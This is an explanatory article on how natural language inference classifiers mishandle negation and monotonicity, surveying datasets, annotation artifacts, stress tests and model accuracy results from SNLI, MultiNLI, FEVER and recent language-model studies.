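# Negation and monotonicity failures in entailment classifiers

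## What entailment classifiers judge, and how negation changes the answer

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the hypothesis, is true given another, the premise. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise makes it false, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. An entailment classifier is a model that assigns these labels, usually a neural network trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs. People use these classifiers to check claims against evidence, to test whether a summary is faithful (supported by its source text, whether or not it is true), and sometimes to supply the reward when training a text generator. The classifiers are known to handle words such as "not", "no" and "without" poorly. Adding one of these words changes which conclusions follow from a text while leaving almost all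 of its other words the same.

### One premise, three hypotheses

To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*) showed crowdworkers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one possibly true and one definitely false. Their instructions used the example "Two dogs are running through a field". "There are animals outdoors" follows from this premise, so the label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the dogs may not be puppies and there may be no stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

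That last label depends on the assumption that both captions describe the same dogs. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and another saying that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they report the same sinking, and the pair is neutral if they report different ones. Annotators who never assume a shared event will find contradictions only between broad general statements, but those who always assume one must hold that a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today". SNLI removes most of this ambiguity by tying each pair to a single photograph, but it returns when someone runs the classifier on news articles, where two sentences may well concern different events.

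SNLI has about 570,000 pairs. Four more annotators labeled roughly a tenth of them, giving each of those pairs five labels. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%. Annotators agreed least on the neutral label. A later corpus, MultiNLI, follows much the same procedure but takes its premises from nine sources of written and spoken American English instead of one collection of captions (*Lost in Inference*, 2024). Much of the research on negation concerns models trained on one or both corpora.

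A typical entailment classifier starts from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The input is a single string with an opening marker, the premise, a separator, the hypothesis and a closing separator. Twelve layers of the network turn each token into a list of numbers that also depends on the tokens around it. A final layer, added for the task, uses the numbers at the opening marker to compute a score for each of the three labels. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Scores of 2 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction become 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusts the network until the annotators' label tends to get the highest probability.

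This design has no special mechanism for "not", so a classifier learns how to handle negation only from general text or the labelled pairs. To check a claim, a user enters the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, then reads the probability of entailment.

### "Contradicted" and "not entailed"

Some versions of the task have only two labels, entailment and everything else. The three-way version, as described in MacCartney and Manning's *An extended model of natural logic* (2009), splits the second label into contradiction and neutral. For a premise p and a hypothesis h, the label is entailment if p entails h, contradiction if p entails the negation of h, and neutral if p entails neither. The first three rounds of Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), the competition at the center of early work on the task, used two labels, and the fourth moved to three.

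A polarity flip is an edit that reverses what a claim asserts by adding or removing a negation. In the hypothesis, it swaps entailment and contradiction, because a premise that entails h contradicts "not h", and one that contradicts h entails "not h". Neutral stays neutral, because a premise that leaves open whether h is true also leaves open whether "not h" is. Given the premise about running dogs, "There are no animals outdoors" is a contradiction, while "No puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, as is the version without "no".

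Negating the premise, by contrast, does not necessarily produce a contradiction. "No dogs are running through a field" leaves open whether "There are animals outdoors" is true, since there may be other animals outdoors, such as a cow.

Fact-checking requires distinguishing claims that a text denies from claims it does not mention. Suppose an article about a drug company never mentions a recall. Then "the company recalled the drug" and "the company did not recall the drug" are both neutral, and a good classifier should give both a low probability of entailment. Treating the first claim's low score as support for the second mistakes a missing statement for a denial. A two-label classifier cannot prevent this mistake because it gives denied and unmentioned claims the same label.

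### Cues and scope

A negation cue is a word or affix that negates, such as "not", "nobody" or the "un-" in "unhappy". Its scope is the part of the sentence it negates, which can be small. "The dog that did not bark is asleep" entails "The dog is asleep", because "not" applies only to the barking. If the cue moves to the main clause, the premise becomes "The dog that barked is not asleep", which contradicts the same hypothesis. Only the second premise contains an important negation, meaning one whose removal would change the correct label. Without "not", the first premise would still entail the hypothesis.

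Scope can also be ambiguous. Sanchez Valencia (1991), in *Studies on Natural Logic and Categorial Grammar*, observes that some English speakers take "All men are not perceptive" to mean that not all men are, yet take "Every man is not perceptive" to mean that none is. van Benthem (2007), in *A Brief History of Natural Logic*, gives the example "Johan harmed no men and ladies", where the reader can't conclude anything about the ladies without deciding whether "no" applies to them too. Finding the right label therefore requires analyzing the sentence's grammar as well as spotting negative words.

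### Upward and downward contexts

Besides exchanging labels, negation changes which substitutions preserve truth. Logicians describe this with the notion of a monotone context. A context is a sentence with a gap in it, and Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models*, use the example "I ate some ___ for breakfast". Think of the context as a function f that takes a phrase and returns a sentence. Between sentences, "a entails b" has its ordinary meaning. Between words or phrases, it means that b applies to everything a applies to, so "apples" entails "fruit". Then:

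- f is upward monotone if, whenever a entails b, f(a) entails f(b).
- f is downward monotone if, whenever a entails b, f(b) entails f(a).

An upward context allows a move from a specific term to a more general one. For example, anyone who ate some apples ate some fruit. A downward context allows only the reverse, so anyone who ate no fruit ate no apples. Some contexts allow neither. *Recent Progress on Monotonicity* (Icard and Moss, 2014) states the definitions for any two sets with a reflexive and transitive ordering, so they also apply to numbers. Adding 7 to two numbers keeps their order, while negating them reverses it.

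Quantifiers have two positions, the first for the noun and the second for the verb phrase, and the two can behave differently. For conditionals, the table treats the if-clause as the first position and the main clause as the second.

| Expression | First position | Second position | A step that preserves truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| some | upward | upward | "Some poodles bark loudly", so "Some dogs bark" |
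| every | downward | upward | "Every dog barks loudly", so "Every poodle barks" |
| no | downward | downward | "No dog barks", so "No poodle barks loudly" |
| few | disputed | downward | "Few dogs bark", so "Few dogs bark loudly" |
| most | neither | upward | "Most dogs bark loudly", so "Most dogs bark" |
| exactly three | neither | neither | none of this kind |
| if | downward | upward | "If a dog barks, the baby wakes and cries", so "If a poodle barks, the baby wakes" |
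| without | downward | (one position only) | "without a doubt", so "without a reasonable doubt" |

Icard and Moss agree with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* on the monotonicity of "some", "every", "no", "most" and "exactly three". Sources differ on the noun after "few". Icard and Moss leave it unmarked, while Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, list it as downward. They most likely differ because "few" has two meanings. Sanchez Valencia defines "few A are B" as true when fewer A's are B than are not. On that definition, "few students smoke" can be true even if all the students at the tobacconist's smoke, so the inference to a narrower noun fails. If "few" means "a small number of", the inference holds, because a subset of the students cannot contain more smokers than the whole. The labels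 in a test set that includes "few" have to follow one meaning, so a classifier that gives a different answer on those items is not necessarily wrong.

With "most", replacing the noun with a broader or narrower one can make a true sentence false. If six of ten students smoke, most students smoke, but perhaps only two of the five who study philosophy do. With "exactly three", this is true of both the noun and the verb phrase, because "exactly three" combines "at least three", which is upward monotone, with "at most three", which is downward monotone.

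The test set that Yanaka and colleagues built counts adding detail to an "if" condition as an entailment, as in "If it is fine tomorrow, we'll go on a picnic". That is right as pure logic, but a speaker who makes this promise hardly means to cover the case where the weather is fine and the car has broken down. The main clause is less of a problem, since it can be made more general and still follow. In their example, if you would take her for a native American on hearing her English, you would take her for an American.

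Many downward words do not look like negations. Yanaka and colleagues list "deny", "avoid", "lack of", "hardly", "rarely" and "unless" alongside "not" and "never". Words such as "ever" and "at all" are a clue to a downward context because they need one to be grammatical, an observation that van Benthem credits to the linguist Bill Ladusaw. For example, English allows "No one will ever succeed" but not "Someone will ever succeed". It also allows "If you ever feel an ache, I will cure it", where the if-clause is a downward context, so the sentence implies the same promise about a headache.

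Word overlap between premise and hypothesis does not show whether an inference is valid. MacCartney and Manning give the premise "Every firm polled saw costs grow more than expected", which entails that every big company in the poll reported cost increases. Replacing "every" with "some" in both sentences leaves the overlap unchanged but makes the inference invalid, because the firm whose costs grew may have been small.

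### Plants and flowers

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) took sentences from SNLI and replaced one noun with a more general or more specific one. One of their pairs illustrates the effect of "not". The premise is "The three children are not holding plants" and the hypothesis is "The three children are not holding flowers".

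Every flower is a plant, so "flowers" entails "plants". "Holding" is an upward context, so "holding flowers" entails "holding plants". "Not" is a downward context, so it reverses the entailment, and "not holding plants" entails "not holding flowers". If the children are not holding plants, they can't be holding flowers, because any flower they held would be a plant.

If the premise and hypothesis are exchanged, the label is neutral. Children who are "not holding flowers" could be holding ferns, so the premise does not entail that they are not holding plants. Their hands could also be empty, so the premise does not contradict that hypothesis either.

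Removing "not" from both sentences swaps the two labels, even though the nouns and the relation between them stay the same. "Holding flowers" entails "holding plants", while "holding plants" neither entails nor contradicts "holding flowers". A classifier that relied on the nouns alone would get both affirmative pairs right and both negated pairs wrong.

### A second negation

Two reversals of entailment direction cancel out. "It is false that the children are not holding flowers" entails "It is false that the children are not holding plants" because "not" reverses the direction and "it is false that" restores it. Sentences this stiff are rare, but ordinary prose can have the same structure with less obvious cues. MacCartney and Manning use the example "Nobody can enter without pants". Pants are clothes, so being without clothes entails being without pants. "Nobody" reverses that direction,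 so the sentence entails "Nobody can enter without clothes". In a plainer example from Yanaka and colleagues, "Not all new workers joined for a dinner" entails "Not all workers joined for a dinner", because "all" makes the noun position downward and "not" makes it upward again.

Steps combine like signs in multiplication. Each upward step counts as +, each downward step as −, and each step that is neither as a dot. Then + times + is +, + times − is −, − times − is +, and anything times a dot is a dot. Icard and Moss give an example of the same pattern in arithmetic. Since 3 < 4, −(7 + 2⁻³) < −(7 + 2⁻⁴), because the minus sign in the exponent reverses the order and the minus sign in front reverses it again.

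The direction therefore depends on whether the number of reversals over a word is odd or even, and a model that reversed the direction once for any sentence containing negation would fail on every case with two reversals. Counting the negative words in the sentence is not enough, because only those whose scope covers the substituted word affect the direction. Van Benthem illustrates this with "No mortal man can slay every dragon". On the natural reading, "no" and "every" both reverse the direction at "dragon", which makes the position upward. If no mortal man can slay every dragon, then none can slay every animal. On a strained reading, the sentence means that, for each dragon, no mortal man can slay it. "Dragon" is then outside the scope of "no", so only "every" reverses the direction, and the sentence entails that no mortal man can slay any red dragon.

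### Where the rules come from

Philosophers reasoned with such substitutions long before anyone formalized them as a calculus. Van Benthem traces them from Aristotle's syllogisms to the medieval doctrine of distribution, which covered both upward and downward substitutions in sentences of any complexity. It was hard to say which positions allow which substitution. According to Sanchez Valencia, William of Ockham's criterion was too complicated to use, Leibniz and De Morgan had none, and the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce found a manageable one that worked only for formal languages.

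The monotonicity calculus determines whether a more general or a more specific term may replace a word in an ordinary-language sentence. Johan van Benthem proposed the core procedure in 1986, and Sanchez Valencia worked it out in his 1991 Amsterdam dissertation. The procedure starts from a grammatical tree of the sentence. Each function word carries a mark for its effect on its argument, plus if it preserves the direction of substitution and minus if it reverses it. The direction at a given word depends on the number of minus signs on the path from that word to the root. If the number is even, a more general term may replace the word, and if it is odd, a more specific one may. If any step on the path lacks a mark, as with the noun after "most", the procedure allows no substitution. Systems like this, which draw inferences from the grammatical form of sentences without first translating them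 into logical formulas, are called natural logic.

MacCartney and Manning (2007) brought this approach to NLI in *Natural Logic for Textual Inference*, and their 2009 paper filled a gap in it. The calculus can express that one term contains another, as "plant" contains "flower", but it cannot express that two terms exclude each other, as "cat" and "dog" do. It therefore cannot derive "Stimpy is not a poodle" from "Stimpy is a cat". The 2009 paper extended the calculus to seven relations between expressions, including two kinds of exclusion, and broke each inference into single edits. In this example, the first edit changes "cat" to "dog", which produces a sentence that the premise excludes. The second inserts "not". Because the premise excludes "Stimpy is a dog", it entails "Stimpy is not a dog". The third edit narrows "dog" to "poodle", which preserves truth under "not", so the premise also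 entails "Stimpy is not a poodle".

The same method covers verbs with a negation built into their meaning. "He refused to fight" entails that he did not fight. In their analysis, "We were not permitted to smoke" also contradicts "We smoked Cuban cigars". Some readers will object that people do smoke without permission. The derivation depends on the meaning it assigns to "permitted", which is less secure here than the mechanical steps of the procedure.

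The NatLog program reached 70% average accuracy on the single-premise problems of FraCaS, a set of textbook-style inferences, and missed only one problem in the section on quantifiers. On the third RTE set, which has longer, more natural premises and depends on paraphrase, dates and relations between entities, it reached 59% with two labels. Adding it to a broader statistical system raised that system's accuracy by 4%. NatLog could handle "no" and "without" because its developers had coded the behaviour of such words by hand, but it could do little with inferences that depended on anything else. Classifiers trained on SNLI and MultiNLI cover far more kinds of inference, but they learn negation only from the examples that crowdworkers happened to write.

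## Negation words taken as a sign of contradiction

For every premise in SNLI and MultiNLI, a crowdworker had to write a sentence that was definitely false, and adding a negation was a quick way to do it. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, for which the worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". The label, contradiction, is correct. But when many workers add negations, a classifier can raise its score by learning that negation words go with contradiction, without learning to work out what they negate. Gururangan and colleagues use the term "annotation artifacts" for such by-products of the way people wrote the data.

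A classifier that treats negation words as a sign of contradiction fails when a negated hypothesis follows from the premise. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander et al., 2018) gives an example from a leading MultiNLI model of the time. The premise was "Enthusiasm for Disney's Broadway production of The Lion King dwindles", and the hypothesis was that the production "is no longer enthusiastically attended". The premise entails the hypothesis, but the model labelled the pair a contradiction. In a sample of the model's mistakes, the researchers attributed 13% to negation words and 29% to the amount of word overlap between the two sentences.

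The experiments that established this bias date from 2018 to 2020 and used models that are now old. Fewer tests of the same cue have been run on language models from 2025 and 2026, and they show a weaker bias.

### Guessing the label without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues measured the link between words and labels with pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a word w and a label c,

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) ]

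Here p(w, c) is the share of training hypotheses that contain w and have the label c, p(w) is the share that contain w, and p(c) is the share that have the label c. The score is zero if the word and the label are unrelated, positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative if less often. Rare words can get extreme scores by accident, so the researchers first added 100 to the raw counts. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction, as were some words with no negative meaning, such as "sleeping" and "cat". "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity in a photograph, and "cat" probably scored high because so many photographs showed dogs.

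The researchers then trained fastText, a simple text classifier based on single words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 67% of the test pairs in SNLI, and 54% and 52% in MultiNLI's two test sets. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

Negation explains only part of this success. None of the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction appeared in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions or 7.6% of MultiNLI's. A later division of MultiNLI makes it possible to work out what the negation words contribute on their own. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, sorted 206,175 training pairs into six groups, by label and by whether the hypothesis contained a negation word. They counted "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", but not "not". *Towards Last-layer Retraining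 for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) gives the size of each group:

| Label | Without a negation word | With a negation word | Share of all hypotheses with a negation word |
|---|---|---|---|
| contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 | 76% |
| neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 | 14% |
| entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 | 10% |

Only 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs, or 0.7%, are entailments with a negation word. Contradictions make up 76% of the hypotheses with a negation word but only a third of all hypotheses. The ratio of these two shares is about 2.3, and its natural logarithm, the pointwise mutual information (PMI), is 0.83. For entailment, the ratio is 0.31 and the PMI is −1.17.

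The four words are a good clue where they occur, but 84% of contradictions contain none of them. A classifier that answered "contradiction" whenever it found one of the four and "entailment" otherwise would be right on 38% of pairs (11,158 contradictions and 67,376 entailments), compared with 33% for always answering "entailment". FastText beat always choosing the most common label by 17 to 19 points on MultiNLI, so most of its advantage must have come from other words.

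### Classifiers that read both sentences

A classifier that also receives the premise could ignore the clue, but the classifiers of the time did not. Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT until it labelled at least 99.9% of the training pairs correctly in each of the six groups. On new pairs, its accuracy averaged 82.5% but was only 65.7% in its worst group. It had fitted the rare training examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

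Accuracy tends to be lowest on neutral pairs with a negation word, according to Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They also tested whether discarding low-confidence answers would avoid these errors. Keeping only the more confident half of all answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group. The model therefore made many of its mistakes on negated hypotheses with high confidence, and a confidence threshold would not catch them.

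These older designs still show the gap under standard training. *UNMASK* (2026) reports worst-group accuracies of 62% for BERT and 71% for RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, though training methods meant to remove the bias raised both figures. The hardest group was again neutral pairs with a negation word, but it contained only 87 pairs, so the margin of error is wide.

How much this matters depends on how the classifier is used. In claim checking, labeling a neutral pair a contradiction does little harm, since either label means that the evidence does not support the claim. It is more harmful when the classifier rejects a claim that the evidence supports, as in the Lion King example.

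### Appending a clause that is always true

Naik and colleagues also built a test that people often cite as evidence of the bias. They added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development set. The added clause is always true, so it changes none of the labels. The best model's accuracy still fell from 74.2% to 39.5%, not far above the 33% that random guessing would give.

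Most of that fall has nothing to do with negation. When Naik and colleagues repeated the test with the clause "and true is true", which contains no negation, accuracy dropped to 47.2%. The clause did not confuse people, whose labels were correct 91% of the time. Of the 34.7 points lost with the negated clause, 27.0 were also lost with this one, so at most 7.7 points (22%) can be due to the negation. Even this may be too high, because the negated clause is also one word longer and introduces the word "false". Across the six models tested, negation accounts for an average of 6 of the 23 points lost.

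Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, ran the same test sets on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which had replaced the earlier designs. These models started with higher accuracy but lost about as much as the earlier ones. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the last column gives the difference in accuracy between the two clauses in percentage points.

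| Model | Tested by | Original | "and true is true" | "and false is not true" | Further loss with negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2017 model | Naik and colleagues | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 7.7 |
| Simple baseline (BiLSTM) | Naik and colleagues | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 5.6 |
| BERT | Aspillaga and colleagues | 86.0 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 3.9 |
| XLNet | Aspillaga and colleagues | 89.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 11.0 |
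| RoBERTa | Aspillaga and colleagues | 90.0 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 5.3 |

The types of error also suggest that the models don't take "not" as a sign of contradiction. If they did, the added clause should have made them label more entailment and neutral pairs as contradictions. Naik and colleagues looked for an increase in those errors and found none. Instead, the models labelled more pairs neutral, perhaps because the extra words made the hypothesis less similar to the premise. Aspillaga and colleagues report that 93% of BERT's errors and 91% of XLNet's were entailments labelled neutral, while 85% of RoBERTa's were neutral pairs labelled entailment. The test shows that an irrelevant clause easily causes errors in these classifiers, but it is poor evidence that they confuse negation with contradiction.

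Aspillaga and colleagues went further and argued that the newer models did not exploit annotation artifacts at all. When they deleted the premises from the development set, all three models scored about 35%, the same as always choosing the most common label. But Gururangan and colleagues had trained their classifier on hypotheses alone, whereas these three models were trained on complete pairs, so there is no reason to expect them to handle an empty premise sensibly. The models could also have scored 35% by giving the same answer to every example, so the result does not show how they use negation words when a premise is present.

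*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng et al., 2019) provides much clearer evidence of the bias. Putting a single negation word such as "nobody" in front of the hypothesis made SNLI models reject almost all true entailments, while no single word was nearly as effective at making them accept false ones.

### Refuted claims in FEVER

The same pattern appeared in fact verification. FEVER is a dataset of claims that a system must check against Wikipedia and label "supports", "refutes" or "not enough info". Its annotators produced false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) ranks two-word phrases by their PMI with a label multiplied by how often the two occur together, which favours common phrases over rare ones. "Did not" comes first for refuted claims,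 which contain 83% of its occurrences in the training data and 90% in the development data. For "yet to", "refused to", "failed to" and "unable to", the training figures are all between 87% and 90%, so the pattern extends to phrases without an explicit "not".

BERT labelled 61.7% of FEVER's claims correctly without seeing any evidence, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label. Some of this could be general knowledge, since a model trained on Wikipedia may have learned facts that show a claim is false. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained an older model on the claims twice, once with word representations learned from other text and once with random ones. It scored 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so outside knowledge added little, and most of the success came from the wording of the claims. *Elastic weight consolidation for better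 bias inoculation* (2020) reports that, on only supported and refuted claims, RoBERTa reached 79% from the claim alone and 92% with the evidence.

An example from Schuster and colleagues shows why a claim's wording is a bad basis for a verdict. "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won in July 2019. The evidence has refuted the claim since then, but a classifier that reacts to "failed to" gives the same verdict before and after the match.

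To measure the effect, the researchers took 239 FEVER pairs and wrote a new claim and new evidence for each, both stating the opposite of the original. For example, the original claim "Aristotle spent time in Athens" comes with evidence that he joined Plato's Academy there. The new claim is "Aristotle did not visit Athens", and its evidence says that he never went. Matching each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs, in which each claim is supported once and refuted once. A classifier that reads only the claim must therefore score 50%. BERT scored 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs but 58.3% on the new ones, and the leading FEVER system of the time fell from 81.8% to 58.7%.

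This fall probably has causes besides negation. The new pairs remove the advantage of every telltale phrase, negative or not. Some of the invented evidence also contradicts well-known facts, as with Aristotle, so a model trained on Wikipedia may have relied on facts it learned there instead of the evidence.

### Language models as writers and as classifiers

Replacing crowdworkers with language models does not remove the artifacts. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three language models from 2023 the instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received. They then trained BERT to predict the labels from the resulting hypotheses alone, without the premises. It scored between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% on the human-written hypotheses, so the labels were even easier to predict from the models' text.

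The link between negation and contradiction varied with the model that generated the data. In the data from Mistral 7B, a small open model, "not" occurred about 8,000 times, and 94% of those occurrences were in contradictions. In GPT-4's data, the ten most common words that indicated contradiction include no negation words. They do include "swimming" and "pool", because GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. A classifier trained on GPT-4's data might therefore learn to associate contradiction less with negation words and more with words like "swimming".

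Language models given the task as a written instruction also did worse on the appended-clause test. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) added one of six negated clauses, such as "and green is not red", to the hypotheses of 3,000 MultiNLI pairs. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, and Gemini-Pro's from 76.2% to 53.1%. With worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4 scored 67.3% on the altered pairs and 83.0% on the originals.

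As in the earlier version of the test, negation cannot explain all of GPT-4's 31-point loss. The model scored 67.4% on another set, in which clauses without negation, such as "and red is red", were repeated five times. This suggests that more than half of the loss did not depend on negation, though the comparison is rough because the number and position of the clauses differ. Some of the negated clauses were also badly chosen. "History never change" is not a logical truth, and "nothing comes from nothing" is debatable. A careful reader could reasonably decide that an unrelated premise does not entail them, and answer "neutral" where the test expects "entailment". Each clause appears in about a sixth of the pairs, and about a third of the pairs are entailments, so these two clauses could account for up to 11 of the 31 points.

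In the most recent study, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models, including Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, so that no model could have seen the pairs in training. Two other language models wrote one set of hypotheses in the style of MultiNLI and another under instructions to avoid known giveaways, such as negation in contradictions. After volunteers checked the labels, 168 pairs remained in the first set and 148 in the second.

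The researchers then deleted words and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived. If s is accuracy on the intact pairs, s′ accuracy after the deletion and g the accuracy of guessing, the measure is

R = 100 × (s′ − g) / (s − g)

Qwen3.8-27B labelled every intact MultiNLI-style pair correctly and had an R of 72 when the nouns were removed. Guessing scores 33%, so the model got about 81% of the pairs right without words that a person would normally need. Across the eight models, R without nouns was 50 to 75 on the MultiNLI-style pairs and 37 to 57 on the pairs without giveaways, and every model did better on the MultiNLI-style pairs. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not", "no" and "never", all seven models they tested this way did better on the pairs without giveaways. R was then 42 to 59 on the MultiNLI-style pairs and 62 to 74 on the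 pairs without giveaways.

Current models can therefore still pick up the clues in MultiNLI-style sentences, which are largely in the small grammatical words. The experiment does not isolate negation, because keeping only nouns and verbs removes all the other small words along with the negation words. Models may also use a clue in a damaged sentence without relying on it in an intact one. All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the intact pairs without giveaways, so they can recognize a contradiction that contains no negation word. The old classifiers had more trouble with true entailments that do contain one, and high scores on these pairs do not show how often current models get such entailments wrong.

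## Negations that the classifier ignores

The opposite error is to keep a pair's label the same when an added negation should change it. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, use the premise "Dr. Pridi was forced into exile, and Field Marshal Pibul again assumed power", which entails "Pibul was a field marshal". A classifier that ignores "not" will also accept "Pibul was not a field marshal", which the premise contradicts. In claim checking, this error usually does more harm than overreacting to a negation word, because it lets through a claim that the evidence refutes.

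### Why benchmark scores do not reveal the error

Hossain and colleagues trained a program to find negation cues, including affixes such as those in "impossible" and "motionless", and ran it on several large collections of English. Negations appear in 23% to 30% of sentences in reviews, conversations and books, and in 9% of sentences in Wikipedia. The share is 22.6% in MultiNLI, 7.2% in RTE and only 1.2% in SNLI, whose premises are photo captions that mostly describe what is in the picture.

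The researchers then read 100 pairs from each corpus that contained a negation. The negation was unimportant in 76% of the pairs from RTE, 48% from SNLI and 52% from MultiNLI. In one pair, the premise describes a man "with no shirt on" who performs with a baton, and the hypothesis mentions only the man and what he does with the baton. The premise would entail the hypothesis even if the man were wearing a shirt.

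A classifier can ignore negation in SNLI and lose almost no accuracy. At most 2.4% of the pairs contain a negation, and only about half of those negations affect the label, so a classifier that ignored every negation but was otherwise perfect would still score nearly 99%.

MultiNLI needs another explanation, since negation is about as common there as in ordinary English. In the MultiNLI sample, 76% of the negations in contradictions were important, compared with 22% in entailments and 17% in neutral pairs. A classifier that treats negation words as a sign of contradiction gets most of the important cases right without modeling the negation's effect. RoBERTa scored 88.0% on MultiNLI pairs with a negation and 87.9% on all pairs.

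The same problem exists outside NLI. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) examines eight corpora for six other kinds of language task. In seven of them, 0.8% to 16% of sentences contain a negation. The figure is 26% in the eighth, WSC, a small set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, but none of the negations examined there were important. None of those examined in WiC, which tests word senses, were important either, and the validation data of COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect, contained no negations.

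The table covers the other five corpora. RoBERTa's scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and account for both missed examples of a label and false alarms. For STS-B, the score is instead the correlation with human ratings. The last column is calculated from the number of examples the researchers read and the share they judged important.

| Corpus | Task | Sentences with a negation | Unimportant negations | RoBERTa, unimportant | RoBERTa, important | Important examples |
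|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | common-sense questions | 14.5% | 45.1% | 0.62 | 0.47 | about 101 |
| SST-2 | sentiment of film reviews | 16.0% | 63.0% | 0.95 | 0.86 | about 97 |
| QQP | whether two questions mean the same | 8.1% | 97.4% | 0.92 | 0.73 | about 26 |
| QNLI | whether a passage answers a question | 8.7% | 97.7% | 0.92 | 0.67 | about 20 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are | 7.1% | 95.6% | 0.85 | 0.57 | about 10 |

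On QNLI, RoBERTa scored 0.91 on examples with a negation and 0.93 on those without, which suggests almost no problem. The drop was much larger for important negations, but that result is based on about 20 examples, and the one for STS-B on about 10. CommonsenseQA and SST-2 provide firmer evidence, with drops of 0.15 and 0.09. Even in those datasets, examples that depend on a negation may be harder for other reasons. Testing for that requires comparing the same sentences with and without the negation.

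### Adding "not" to existing pairs

Hossain and colleagues built such a test from 500 randomly chosen pairs in each of RTE, SNLI and MultiNLI. They added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, adjusting the grammar where necessary. This gave three new pairs for each original, and annotators labelled all 4,500 new pairs by hand.

The labels need to be judged again because negating the premise has no fixed effect on them, as with the dogs in the field. One MultiNLI pair has the premise "The lot upon which it is built had been vacant" and the hypothesis "The lot had been vacant". One SNLI pair has the premise "Two people are working on computers" and the hypothesis "Two people are near the computers".

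| Where "not" stands | Vacant lot | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere (original) | entailment | entailment |
| premise only | contradiction | neutral |
| hypothesis only | contradiction | contradiction |
| both | entailment | neutral |

The sentences about the lot make the same claim, so negating either one reverses the label. But people who are not working on computers may or may not be near them.

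Two annotators labelled each new pair independently, and another person settled their disagreements. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.85 for RTE, 0.81 for SNLI and 0.72 for MultiNLI. Some labels are open to dispute. In one pair labelled as entailment, the premise says that a storm "is not blamed for several deaths" and the hypothesis says that a storm has not caused loss of life, but a storm may kill people without anyone blaming it.

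The researchers trained RoBERTa, XLNet and BERT on the original corpora. The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa, the best of the three overall, in percent. The "baseline" columns give the accuracy of always choosing the most common label in that row.

| Test pairs | RTE baseline | RTE RoBERTa | SNLI baseline | SNLI RoBERTa | MultiNLI baseline | MultiNLI RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all | 52.7 | 75.8 | 33.8 | 91.6 | 35.5 | 87.9 |
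| Original, with a negation | 51.2 | 78.1 | 54.4 | 91.7 | 50.2 | 88.0 |
| New, "not" in premise | 80.2 | 70.8 | 62.0 | 46.4 | 45.8 | 66.2 |
| New, "not" in hypothesis | 91.0 | 51.4 | 41.0 | 63.6 | 47.6 | 70.4 |
| New, "not" in both | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.8 | 45.8 | 47.0 | 63.6 |
| New, all | 78.9 | 62.5 | 56.5 | 51.9 | 39.3 | 66.7 |

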